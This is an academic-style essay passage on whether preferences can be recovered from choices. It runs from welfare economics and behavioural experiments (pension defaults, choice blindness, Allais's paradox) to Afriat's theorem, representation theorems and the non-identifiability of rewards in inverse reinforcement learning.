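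Dietrich and List also claim that their framework helps to predict choices in situations nobody has yet observed, because properties can recur in new combinations. For instance, if the guest found one apple in an empty kitchen late at night, and politeness no longer motivated him, he would take it. An observer who had recorded only that he sometimes declines apples would have no basis for this prediction.

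However, the reasons in the model are motivating reasons, which need not seem good even to the person they motivate. Quinn's radio man fits the model if one property motivates him, that of getting a radio turned on, and he ranks having that property above lacking it. The model then yields a preference for turning on radios, even though he sees nothing good in doing so. An observer who inferred that property from his choices would correctly explain his behaviour, but would still have to ask whether the property counts in favour of anything.

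## Experiments on choosers, and choice as evidence of what is good for them

A pattern of choice can be evidence that something is worth having even if the pattern gives nobody a reason by itself. In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, Hausman and McPherson (2009) argue that welfare economics needs choice only as evidence of this kind. They accept that satisfying people's preferences is not the same as making them better off, because people care about more than themselves and sometimes prefer what is worse for them because of false beliefs. But they think people's preferences reliably indicate what is good for them when people are concerned with their own interests and judge those interests reasonably well.

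Daniel Hausman later developed this view. According to Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, he treats choices as evidence of what benefits people when three conditions hold:

1. They have true beliefs about the available options.
2. They are competent judges of what is good for them.
3. They are aiming at their own good.

Hersch illustrates the conditions with a drink that contains arsenic. Someone might drink it without knowing what arsenic is, or knowingly, to convince the authorities that the water supply is poisonous. In more ordinary cases, a smoker keeps smoking out of weakness of will even though he knows he would be better off stopping, and a mildly hungry person gives her sandwich to a famished stranger.

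Her choice to give the sandwich away is poor evidence that going hungry is good for her, but quite good evidence that she had a reason to do so. An observer interested in her reasons can therefore drop the assumption that she aims at her own good. He still has to assume that she is well informed, that she judges well what is worth doing, and that she acts on her judgement. The last assumption is false of the smoker, and may be false of people who want a drug without liking it.

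Consistency cannot replace these conditions. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, imagine a man whose happiness we can measure perfectly, and who always picks the option that makes him least happy, perhaps because of a mental problem or a bad rule of thumb. His choices satisfy the weak axiom and a utility function could represent them, but it would rank his options in the reverse order of the happiness they give him.

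An economist therefore needs a way to tell when the conditions hold. Hausman relies on platitudes, such as that enjoyment improves people's lives and illness worsens them, which do not depend on any philosophical theory of welfare. He admits that without some notion of what is good for people, economists could not treat preferences as evidence of it. Hersch points out that platitudes are available mainly where nobody needs to consult people's choices. They do not settle whether school uniforms should be cotton or polyester. To use parents' choices as evidence there, an economist has to assume that parents judge fabrics about as well as they judge the things platitudes cover. Hersch adds that similar reasoning would support using life satisfaction surveys or life expectancy figures. If these measures favour different policies, Hausman's account gives no reason to rely on the choices.

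In *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Sarch (2015) argues that Hausman and McPherson still have to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough evidence of what is good for a person, or the best evidence available. Whether they are is partly an empirical question, and psychologists and economists have run many experiments that bear on it.

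### Default enrolment in pension plans

Many American employers offer a 401(k) plan, a retirement account into which employees pay part of their wages. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large company that, in April 1998, changed how employees joined its plan. Employees hired before then had to sign up. The company enrolled those hired later unless they opted out, and put 3% of their pay into a low-risk fund. By the middle of 1999, 86% of the later group belonged to the plan, compared with 49% of those hired in the year before the change, even though the earlier group had more time to join.

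Both groups could choose whether to be in the plan. If the groups were otherwise alike, and nobody joined only because the company had *not* enrolled them, the default would have determined whether about 37% of employees were in the plan. These employees would make up nearly three-quarters of the 51% who did not sign up under the old rules. An employee's failure to sign up was therefore weak evidence that she was better off without a pension, or even that she thought so. An observer can learn more from an employee's signing up under the old rules or opting out under the new ones, because both took some effort.

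Madrian and Shea also found that many automatically enrolled employees kept both the default contribution and the default fund, a combination that few earlier employees had picked. They attribute this partly to inertia and partly to employees treating the default as investment advice. Employees who were hired before automatic enrolment began but joined the plan afterwards were also more likely to choose the default fund, though nobody had put them in it, which supports the second explanation. If an employee keeps the default because she trusts the company's advice, her choice is evidence of what is good for her only if that advice is good.

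Inertia could be a mistake or a sensible response to a decision that hardly matters yet. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) describes a model by the economist Taha Choukhmane that supports the second interpretation. In the model, changing a contribution is as much trouble to an employee as losing $250, and she keeps all of her employer's matching payments only if she stays in the job long enough. A new employee therefore gains little by joining the savings plan at once, or by opting out if the company has enrolled her. She can also make up for a slow start by saving more later.

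Choi and colleagues' results fit this fairly well. They compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after nine firms introduced automatic enrolment, automatic increases in contributions, or both, with 55,937 hired in the year before. Extrapolating from first-year contributions, and assuming that 85% of employees accept the automatic increases, would suggest that these policies raised saving by 2.6% of income. The estimate fell to 0.6% when they allowed for what happened later. Employees who had to sign up themselves partly caught up, and many people left before the employer's contributions were fully theirs. People who left also withdrew 42% of the money in their accounts. In a larger group of 21 firms, only 43% of employees accepted the first automatic increase. Choi and colleagues warn that their sample of firms is small, though statistics from larger samples suggest that the same factors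 matter elsewhere.

The withdrawals do not show that the employees had been indifferent about saving. In a model by some of the same economists, people are slow to join a plan because they give too much weight to the present. Automatic enrolment therefore raises their saving at first, but the same bias leads them to spend the money when they change jobs. Both failing to join and cashing out are errors on that model, whereas on Choukhmane's, failing to join at first costs an employee very little.

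If employees kept defaults only because little was at stake, they would abandon an expensive one. *Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate* (2023) examines a British firm with an unusually high default. A year after joining, about a quarter of its employees were still at 12%, compared with roughly half in plans with lower defaults. The higher stakes evidently led more people to choose for themselves. But those who stayed had lower incomes than one would expect of people contributing that much, and 12% of a low income is a lot to give up out of indifference. Near-indifference probably explains much of what new employees do under a modest default, but some of those who stay at an expensive one are more likely making a mistake.

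### Choice blindness

In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested whether people notice when they do not get what they chose. They showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to say which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for an explanation. Three times with each person, he used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected one instead. People noticed at once in only about 13% of these trials, and including suspicions they voiced later raised the figure only to about a quarter. Some people explained their choice by citing features that only the rejected woman had, such as her earrings.

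The effect also occurs outside the laboratory. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) had 180 supermarket customers taste two jams or smell two teas, pick one and then sample it again. When the experimenters secretly switched the samples, customers detected no more than a third of the switches. Many did not notice the switch even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

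People may have missed the switches only because they did not much care which face or jam they had picked. Someone who finds two faces almost equally attractive has no reason to check which one she has been handed. But in the study with photographs, people were no better at noticing a switch between dissimilar faces than between similar ones, which suggests that indifference does not fully explain the result.

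Alternatively, people may have known what they preferred when they chose but quickly lost track of it. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment and, for some of the choices, had an interviewer help people recall in detail how they had made up their minds. People then detected about 80% of the switches, compared with about a third without this help. So the original experiment casts more doubt on people's explanations of their choices than on the choices themselves.

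There is also some evidence that people form preferences by choosing, or by believing that they have chosen. Johansson and colleagues (2014) later showed people the same pairs of faces. People who had received the face they rejected, and had not noticed, became more likely to choose that face the second time. Their second choice resulted partly from a false belief about the first, but it could still be good evidence about their welfare from then on. If a customer comes to like grapefruit jam because she thinks she chose it, she may really enjoy eating it. But an observer would be wrong to take her later purchases as proof that grapefruit jam had suited her all along.

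### Breaking rules that one accepts

In other experiments, researchers let people reconsider choices that broke a rule of rational choice. The best-known problem of this kind comes from the economist Maurice Allais. Suppose that someone will draw one of a hundred numbered tickets, and that the prize depends on which option you have picked:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
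| A | £1 million | £1 million | £1 million |
| B | Nothing | £5 million | £1 million |
| C | £1 million | £1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | £5 million | Nothing |

Many people choose A over B, because A makes them rich for certain, but choose D over C. These choices break a rule proposed by the statistician Leonard Savage, that people should ignore any outcome that is the same whichever option they pick. Tickets 12 to 100 give the same prize under A as under B, and the same prize under C as under D. Without those tickets, the choice between A and B is identical to the choice between C and D. Savage reported that he had at first chosen A and D, but when he set the problem out in this way, he decided he had made a mistake and changed his mind.

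Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky (1974), in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?*, tested whether other people would do the same. They gave 29 students Allais's problem and a similar one, showed them written arguments for obeying and for breaking the rule, and let them choose again. Most of the students kept their original answers, and breaking the rule remained common. Some may not have followed the argument for obeying it, or may have disliked changing an answer. But others may have had a reason that the rule leaves out. Drawing ticket 1 after turning down a certain million would be horrible, and someone who takes A to avoid that regret is not obviously making an error.

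In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck (2022) first asked people which of several rules they wanted their choices to obey, with a financial incentive to answer honestly, and then had them choose between lotteries. When someone's choices broke a rule they had accepted, the experimenters pointed this out and let them change the choices, give up the rule or leave both as they were. Most people wanted to obey the standard rules, and many changed their choices to fit. These revisions are better evidence of error than a broken rule alone would be, because the choosers had accepted the rule themselves.

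Daniel Benjamin, Mark Fontana and Miles Kimball (2020) found something similar in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*. They asked 596 students at Cornell University to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, then showed them where their choices were inconsistent. The students' revised choices followed almost all of the standard rules more closely and were less cautious on average. The exception was a rule connected with regret. This exception fits the more charitable interpretation of Slovic and Tversky's students.

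However, people sometimes revise a choice without correcting a mistake. They may change an answer because the experimenter seems to expect it, or because the second question draws attention to something different. Ertemel (2026), in *Directional Revision under Two-Horizon Deliberation*, contrasts his approach with a 2024 study by Zachary Breig and Paul Feldman, which treats revised choices as mistakes. Ertemel imagines a family with some money to spare that can replace a working car with a more comfortable one, or keep the old car and give more to charity. Suppose the family chooses the new car, then thinks harder about the distant consequences and decides to give the money away. In Ertemel's model, more thought about those consequences can move the family only towards the option that does better on them. But the model does not imply that choosing the new car was an error. Thinking harder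 about years of uncomfortable journeys might have moved the family the other way.

Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects who changed their choices had probably made errors by their own standards, whereas the students who rejected Savage's rule may have disagreed with it. Ertemel's household could be nearly indifferent, or forming its preference as it thinks. Any of these could lead to the same change of choice, so an observer who saw only the choices before and after could not tell which was the reason.

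### Discarding suspect choices

Welfare economists have responded to such findings by trying to keep the informative choices and discard the others. B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel (2009) propose the most influential rule in *Beyond Revealed Preference*. They describe a choice situation by the available options together with the conditions in which the person chooses, such as which option is the default. The economist first removes any situation in which the choice is suspect. Then:

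x is better than y for the person if and only if, in the situations that remain, she never chooses y when x is available.

The rule may leave two options unranked, but it cannot rank options in a circle as long as the remaining situations include one in which the person can choose from all of them. Suppose it ranked x above y, y above z and z above x. If she had to choose from all three, she could not choose y because x is available, z because y is available, or x because z is available. But she has to choose something, so the rule cannot produce this ranking.

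Its verdicts depend heavily on which situations the economist removes. Suppose that a woman works for two firms in turn. Each lets her pay 3% of her wages into a pension or pay in nothing, and the firms differ only in their defaults:

| Situation | Default | Her choice |
|---|---|---|
| First firm | Pay in nothing | Pay in nothing |
| Second firm | Pay in 3% | Pay in 3% |

If the economist counts both choices, neither option counts as better for her, since she has chosen each when the other was available. If he excludes her choice at the first firm, paying in 3% counts as better, and if he excludes her choice at the second, paying in nothing does. He might have a good reason to exclude the first, such as her never having opened the letter about the pension. But perhaps she didn't open the letter at the second firm either. He would then have to exclude both choices and would have none left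 to judge by.

Bernheim and Rangel want economists to justify discarding choices with evidence about how people perceive, remember and pay attention. They mention American visitors to Britain who step into the road after checking for traffic only on the left. These visitors plainly believe, wrongly, that the road is clear, so nobody concludes that they want a car to hit them. Their mistake is a convincing reason to discard the choice, and recognizing it doesn't require a theory of what makes life go well.

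The pension is harder, because an employee can understand both options and still do whatever the default makes easiest. In *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans*, Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2015) asked which default would be best for employees. They found that the answer depends on which theory explains the employees' behaviour and which of their choices count as relevant to welfare, and that almost any default could be best under some combination of the two. The two defaults with reasonably robust support were the highest contribution that the employer would match and zero. Bernheim and colleagues identify the kinds of evidence that would help to decide between them, but a company that wants to be guided by its employees' choices could defend either enrolling everyone at a high rate or enrolling nobody.

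Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin approach mistakes differently in a series of papers that includes *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007). They argue that people's choices can themselves reveal a mistake, if the economist makes an assumption about what people care about. The gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of heads makes tails more likely, is a good illustration. Suppose that a fair coin has just landed heads three times, and a man can have either £10 if the next toss is heads or £9 if it is tails. He takes the bet on tails. Let p be the probability that he gives to tails, and u the value to him of an amount of money, with u(0) = 0. If he prefers the bet with the greater expected value, then:

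p × u(9) > (1 − p) × u(10).

Since £10 is worth more to him than £9, p must be greater than one half. But the true probability is one half, so his belief is false. The economist can combine the man's desire for money with the correct probability and conclude that the bet on heads would have been better for him, because it pays £5 on average and the bet on tails pays £4.50.

The conclusion depends on the assumption that the man cares only about the money and not about how he wins it. If he enjoys winning on tails more than on heads, by an amount worth more than £1 to him, he has made no mistake. Further bets might help the economist tell the two explanations apart, but only with other assumptions about the man's tastes. Here the assumption that he cares only about the money is very reasonable, since few people care which side of a coin makes them richer. It is much less obvious what an economist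 should assume people care about when they decide whether to save, smoke or eat another biscuit.

### Purified preferences

In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent*, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden (2016) argue that many behavioural economists try to work out what a person would have chosen without errors of attention, memory, reasoning and self-control, and treat these "purified" preferences as her real ones. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden object that this amounts to picturing her as a perfectly rational agent, with consistent preferences that don't depend on context, inside a psychological shell that interferes with the agent's attempts to act on them. They find no psychological evidence that people contain such an agent.

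Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden develop the objection with a cafeteria where customers tend to take whichever food comes first on the counter, whether it is cake or fruit. An economist might say that a customer has a true preference for one of these, and that the layout sometimes distracts her from it. They ask what she would choose if she had unlimited powers of attention, memory, reasoning and self-control. She might still want cake more when she sees it first, because seeing food can make it more appealing. This need not involve any false belief or bad reasoning. If so, removing her errors would not make her preference any less dependent on the layout.

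This objection is strong against anyone who assumes that removing a person's errors must leave a consistent preference, but weaker against the claim that people make errors. The American in London has a false belief about the traffic, and we can correct it without supposing that there is a more rational agent inside him. Hausman argues similarly in *On the Econ Within* (2016) that economists can correct for mistakes in people's preferences without claiming to describe a hidden part of the mind. Lukas Beck, in *The Econ Within or the Econ Above?* (2023), says that purification can rely on requirements of coherence among a person's attitudes. These requirements are standards for assessing the person, so they need not describe an agent inside her.

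Bernheim has also replied (*In Defense of Behavioral Welfare Economics*, 2021) that his approach allows for people who form their judgements as they go along, and whose judgements depend on the context. If the customer understands her options however the counter is arranged, the economist should keep both choices and accept that neither food is clearly better for her. This answers the charge that he must believe in an inner agent, but it also means that he will often have no verdict in the kind of case that first made economists want to purify preferences.

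How much this matters depends on the role we give preferences. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* supports theories on which satisfying informed preferences constitutes welfare. If the customer has no settled preference between cake and fruit, even when fully informed, these theories may imply that neither is better for her. Hausman and McPherson treat preferences only as evidence of welfare, so they can say that her choices are weak evidence and look at her health instead. Hausman (2012), in *Why Satisfy Preferences?*, accepts that there is little reason to satisfy preferences when they are not good evidence of welfare. Sugden thinks economists should stop trying to find out what is good for people and instead judge institutions by the opportunities they give people to get whatever they turn out to want.

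The replies show that economists can discard some choices without believing in an inner rational agent, but not that they can do so without deciding what counts as an error. A false belief about traffic is an easy case, because almost everyone agrees about the facts and why they matter. Weakness of will is harder. If a woman resolves in the morning not to have a biscuit and takes one in the afternoon, an economist could discard the afternoon choice because she was tired and the tin was in front of her, or the morning resolution because she was not hungry and had forgotten how pleasant biscuits are. Her own opinion would help, but it may change between morning and afternoon, so the economist would have to decide which opinion to believe. A company that treats the hours people spend on its website as a sign of what they want has already made such a decision.

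### What observers think a person truly wants

When ordinary people decide which parts of someone's behaviour reflect the person "deep down", their own values may influence them. In the first study of *Value Judgments and the True Self*, George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe (2014) found that observers were more likely to see the true self in behaviour that they considered morally good. For example, people tend to think that a neglectful father's true self has emerged when he becomes devoted, but that a devoted father who becomes neglectful has lost touch with his true self.

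This could mean that people are optimists about human nature and largely agree about what is good. So in the second study, Newman, Bloom and Knobe used moral questions on which liberals and conservatives disagree. Each group tended to see the true self in the behaviour that its own values favoured. In the third study, they varied whether a belief or a feeling caused a person's behaviour and found the same tendency in both cases, so observers were not just following a general rule that feelings are more authentic than beliefs, or the reverse.

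Knobe illustrates the disagreement with a Christian preacher who told other men to resist their attraction to men while feeling the same attraction himself. A liberal and a conservative can agree about everything the preacher has said, felt and done, yet disagree about what he truly wants. The liberal may think the attraction is what he truly wants and his religion is holding him back, while the conservative may think he truly wants to live by his faith and the attraction is a temptation.

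Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2018) later found the belief in a good true self among people in the United States, Russia, Singapore and Colombia, and even among people with a low opinion of humanity. These studies were mostly about moral behaviour, and the observers were not economists trying to be impartial. An economist who removes a choice because the chooser misread a form can check her judgement, as the observers could not, by reading the form and asking the chooser what he thought it said. She has no comparable check when two people understand their pensions equally well, one opts out to pay for a year of travelling, and she has to decide whether that is what he really wanted.

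## Theorems on what can be recovered from behaviour

The liberal and the conservative already agree about what the preacher does, so they could not settle their disagreement about what he truly wants by watching him for another year. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have proved theorems about when the recovery claim holds, that is, when an observer can work out a person's preferences from her behaviour. The best-known positive result concerns shopping.

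### What a list of purchases can establish

In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat worked out which lists of purchases could come from a shopper who maximises a utility function. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, prove his theorem and survey the research that followed. The observer has a finite list of shopping trips, with the prices and the bundle bought on each. A purchase x is revealed preferred to another bundle if that bundle cost no more than x at the time, and strictly revealed preferred if it cost less. Afriat's test, which economists now call the *generalised axiom of revealed preference*, is:

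There is no sequence of purchases x₁, x₂, …, xₖ in which each is revealed preferred to the next and xₖ is strictly revealed preferred to x₁.

The weak axiom compares purchases two at a time, but this test also catches longer cycles. Anyone who maximises utility and always wants more will pass it. In a forbidden cycle, utility would never rise along the sequence, so x₁ would have at least as much utility as xₖ, but the last step would require xₖ to have more utility than x₁. Afriat proved the converse, that any finite list of purchases that passes the test fits some utility function.

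The proof shows how to build the function. For each trip t, the economist looks for a number uₜ and a positive number λₜ such that, for every pair of trips s and t:

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ × (cost of bundle s at trip t's prices − cost of bundle t at trip t's prices).

Such numbers exist exactly when the list passes the test, and a computer can find them easily. The utility of any bundle is then the smallest value, across all trips t, of uₜ + λₜ × (the bundle's cost at trip t's prices − what the shopper spent on trip t). This function is concave, which means roughly that a second helping never adds more utility than the first. Any list that fits a utility function on which more is better therefore also fits a concave one, so no list of this kind could show that a shopper's utility was not concave.

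Suppose that the office manager who bought buns and coffees had placed his two orders the other way round. On Monday, when buns cost £1 and coffees £2, he buys six buns and two coffees for £10. On Tuesday, when buns cost £2 and coffees £1, he buys four buns and three coffees for £11. He could have afforded Tuesday's order on Monday, but Monday's order would have cost £14 on Tuesday, so he passes the test. For b buns and c coffees, both of these utility functions fit his purchases:

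U(b, c) = the smaller of b + 2c − 10 and 2b + c − 11

V(b, c) = the smaller of b + 2c − 7 and 2b + c − 11

On each day, both functions give his actual order the highest score of any order he could afford. But U gives four buns and three coffees a score of 0 and seven buns and one coffee a score of −1, whereas V gives them 0 and 2. If he could have either order for free, he would choose the first under U and the second under V. More purchases at other prices would help the observer choose between U and V, though other functions would still fit.

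The test also depends on an assumption about what shoppers want. Dziewulski and his co-authors point out that a constant utility function fits every list, including the inconsistent ones, because someone who is indifferent between all bundles might buy anything. Afriat excludes this case by assuming that the shopper would always prefer some slightly different bundle. That assumption is very plausible for people buying lunch, but the observer didn't learn it from the receipts.

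### Belief and desire

The office manager could see what he was buying, but when people are unsure what they will get, their choices depend on their beliefs as well as their desires. This is how Tony and Vincent chose the same restaurant despite having opposite preferences. A small calculation shows why this dependence on beliefs is hard to avoid.

Suppose that the office worker has to choose between two closed tins. She knows that one contains shortbread and the other ginger nuts, and she takes the left one. Let p be the probability she gives to the shortbread being on the left, and let s and g be the values to her of shortbread and ginger nuts. If she chooses the tin with the greater expected value, then:

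p × s + (1 − p) × g > (1 − p) × s + p × g,

which simplifies to (2p − 1) × (s − g) > 0.

The product is positive if she prefers shortbread and expects to find it on the left, or if she prefers ginger nuts and expects to find them on the left. The observer can infer from her choice that she expects to find the biscuit she prefers on the left, but not which biscuit she prefers or where she believes each one is.

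The observer could open the tins and assume that she believes what she sees. Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage found a more systematic method, which uses a person's preferences among many bets. In *Rejecting Representationalism*, Meacham and Weisberg describe the typical *representation theorem*, according to which, if those preferences obey certain conditions, such as transitivity, exactly one probability function and one utility function represent her as maximising expected utility. In Savage's version, the utility function is unique except for the choice of a zero and a unit, as with a temperature scale.

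Savage's method seems to separate belief from desire, but it assumes that a prize is worth the same to a person whatever else happens. Suppose the office worker thinks tomorrow is equally likely to be cold or warm, and enjoys a biscuit twice as much on a cold day. She will value a bet that pays a biscuit if it is cold twice as highly as one that pays a biscuit if it is warm. Somebody who enjoys biscuits equally in all weathers and thinks the chance of cold is two-thirds would value the bets in the same ratio. The theorem would assign both people a two-thirds probability of cold, although the office worker thinks the chance is a half.

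Meacham and Weisberg object more generally that being able to represent someone in a certain way does not show what she is like. We can represent a cash machine as a bank teller with a tireless work ethic. Suppose that Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility, then acquires Moriarty's beliefs and utilities but somehow keeps his old preferences. The theorem would still assign him his old beliefs and utilities, though he no longer has them. To draw conclusions about Holmes's mind from the theorem, we must also assume that the functions it assigns him describe what he really believes and wants.

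Meacham and Weisberg argue that this addition is either unjustified or uninteresting. If it is an empirical claim about ordinary people, the evidence is against it. People's preferences violate the theorem's conditions, as in Allais's problem, and other theories predict their choices better. Many people would drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. If the claim covers only people whose preferences satisfy the conditions, nobody has evidence about how such people's minds would work. The alternative is to *define* utility as whatever the theorem assigns, but then utility may have little to do with desire. Meacham and Weisberg imagine Jones, who wants the glass of whisky in front of him more than anything, but pours it down the sink. As long as his choices are consistent, the theorem can represent him as a puritan who wanted to pour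 it away.

Another difficulty is that the theorem's belief function is unique only among those that obey the laws of probability. If p is that function, then 1/(1 − p) − 2 ranks every possibility in the same order, though it turns a probability of 0.5 into 0 and a probability of 0.9 into 8. Someone with these degrees of belief could have the same preferences if she combined them with her desires in a different way. Lyle Zynda replies that two such functions describe the same state of mind in different notation. Meacham and Weisberg answer that the sizes of the differences between degrees of belief matter, because they help to explain why people choose instantly between a bet on an obvious truth and a bet on an absurdity, but take longer to choose between bets on two absurdities.

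This answer relies on evidence other than preferences, namely how long people hesitate. It suggests that the recovery claim needs a well-tested psychological theory of how beliefs and desires produce choices, which could justify inferring them from choices. The representation theorem is neither such a theory nor evidence for one.

### Rewards and noisy choices

Most research on inverse reinforcement learning sets the problem of belief aside by assuming that the person knows how her actions affect the world. The observer then has to infer only her reward function. The standard model has these parts:

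- *States* (s) are the situations she can be in, such as sitting at her desk after an early lunch.
- *Actions* (a) are what she can do, such as taking a biscuit.
- *Transition probabilities* give the chance that an action in one state will lead to another state.
- The *reward function* R(s, a) gives a number for each action in each state.
- The *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step she has to wait.
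- A *policy* (π) is a rule, which may involve chance, for choosing an action in each state.

A perfect planner follows the policy with the highest expected value of R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where R₀ is the reward now, R₁ the reward one step later, and so on. An action's value therefore includes the rewards it leads to. If eating a biscuit now would spoil the office worker's dinner, eating it may have a low long-run value even though its immediate reward is high.

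Rawat and Rust explain that such a problem almost always has a single best action in each state, so a perfect planner would always do the same thing in the same state. To allow for people who vary, researchers usually assume the noisily rational model. When there are two options, and Δ is the long-run value of one minus that of the other, the probability of choosing the first is:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ)).

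The number β measures how closely her choices follow her rewards. If β is zero, she is equally likely to take either option. If it is large and positive, she nearly always takes the better option, and if it is negative, she takes the worse option more often than not.

The office worker took a biscuit on seven afternoons out of ten. If her chance of taking one is 0.7 each time, then βΔ is the natural logarithm of 0.7/0.3, or about 0.85. If β is 1, a biscuit is better for her by 0.85. If β is 2, Δ is 0.42, and she is a more careful chooser with a milder liking for biscuits. If β is −1, Δ is −0.85. She would then be better off without the biscuit, according to her own reward function, and would tend to choose against her own interest.

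With only ten afternoons of data, the 95% confidence interval for βΔ runs from about −0.6 to 2.6. Another thousand afternoons would narrow that range a great deal, but they would not help the observer separate β from Δ, because the formula contains only their product. Mistaking a Δ of 1 for 2 would often be harmless, since doubling every reward leaves their order unchanged, but mistaking it for −1 reverses the order. Researchers avoid this reversal by assuming that β is positive, which is reasonable but could not have been learned from her afternoons at the tin.

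### Different rewards for the same behaviour

Even a perfect planner's rewards may be impossible to recover from behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell characterise all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. Martin notes in *Lecture6 IRL* that these always include the function that gives every action zero reward. Under that function no action is worse than another, so anything a person does is optimal. Ng and Russell call such solutions degenerate. One of their remedies is to look for the reward function under which the person's actual choices beat the next-best alternatives by the widest margin. This gives a more useful answer than zero, but people's real preferences don't generally make their choices as clear-cut as possible.

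Other reward functions are less obviously empty. In a 1999 paper, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell show that anyone can add the following amount to the reward for moving from state s to state s′ without changing which policies are optimal:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here Φ, the *potential*, can be any function that gives each state a number. Suppose that γ is 0.9, and that Φ is 10 at the kettle and 0 at the desk. The office worker earns an extra 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 for walking to the kettle, and loses 10 for walking back. Since the loss comes a step later, it counts as 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the round trip adds nothing. The same cancellation happens on every route. Over a whole sequence of moves, the additions come to:

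(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

Each positive term cancels the negative term after it, leaving −Φ(s₀). This depends only on where she starts, so it cannot affect which policy is best. Yet someone who looked at the individual rewards would think she loves walking to the kettle and hates walking back. Ng, Harada and Russell also prove that, apart from multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, this is the only kind of change guaranteed to preserve the best policy without further assumptions about the environment.

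The noisily rational model has the same problem. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that the model always fits if the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. For the office worker, this gives −0.36 for taking a biscuit and −1.20 for going without. The difference is 0.85, as before, but the numbers only restate how often she does each thing. The model can therefore fit any behaviour in which every action has a nonzero probability, so a good fit is no evidence that the person is noisily rational. Afriat's test is more informative in this respect, because a shopper can fail it.

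The observer does not need to choose between these reward functions to compare policies in an unchanged environment. From any given state, one policy is better than another by the same amount under all of them. If the environment changes, the comparison can depend on the choice of reward function. Suppose an engineer recorded the extra 9 points as a reward for turning left out of the office, because that led to the kettle. If the kettle moves and turning left now leads to a cupboard, a robot that uses these rewards will have a 9-point incentive to visit the cupboard.

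### Splitting behaviour into goals and mistakes

In these examples the observer knew, or assumed, roughly how a person turns her rewards into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what he could learn without any such assumption. They make his task easy in every other way by supposing that he knows how the environment works and knows the person's whole policy, including what she would do in situations that never arise. Observing her further would therefore teach him nothing.

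Armstrong and Mindermann then divide the policy into two parts, a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, so it contains all of the person's skill, bias and weakness of will. A pair is compatible with her policy π if p(R) = π. Their first theorem is that *every* reward function belongs to some compatible pair. The proof takes one line, because one possible planner produces π whatever the reward function is.

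Suppose that the office worker follows a fixed rule, which is to take a biscuit unless lunch was late. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three simple pairs that are compatible with any policy, and for her they would be:

| Planner | Reward function | What she would be like |
|---|---|---|
| Follows her rule whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and acts mechanically |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever her rule prescribes, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does, and never makes a mistake |
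| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever her rule prescribes, 0 for anything else | She wants to do anything except what she does, and always fails |

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the evidence equally well by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. One might hope that it would eliminate these three. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue as follows:

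1. Anyone who has a compatible pair can get the person's policy by running the planner on the reward function. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Each pair in the table needs only a few lines of code in addition to a program for the policy.
3. These pairs are therefore about as simple as a compatible pair can be, and simplicity gives the observer no reason to reject them.
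4. Take the pair that describes the person correctly. If we reverse the sign of every reward, and have the planner reverse the signs back before it starts, we get the same policy from a pair that is almost exactly as simple.

The fourth step is especially damaging because it means the observer cannot use simplicity to determine whether the office worker wants biscuits or wants to avoid them.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the correct pair is *more* complex than those in the table, so that a preference for simplicity would lead the observer away from it. They argue informally that an accurate planner would have to include people's biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the planner would have to reproduce both this effect and the fact that it was stronger for chocolate than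 for wine. People disagree about which choices are irrational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument, so a description of someone's mistakes also contains information about whoever is judging them. The conjecture is plausible, but the main result does not need it, because Occam's razor would still not select the correct pair if it were as simple as the others.

The argument depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the correct pair was the single symbol "0" and every other pair took millions of symbols, but only if they already knew which pair was correct. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their result to languages that can express operations such as "reverse the sign" briefly. They also consider other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time makes little difference. Requiring the planner and the reward function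 to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but not a mixture that used one pair in some situations and another in the rest.

A robot that knew only the policy could do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the robot does, some reward function would make its actions at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake. The robot cannot rule out that reward function, because every reward function is compatible with the policy.

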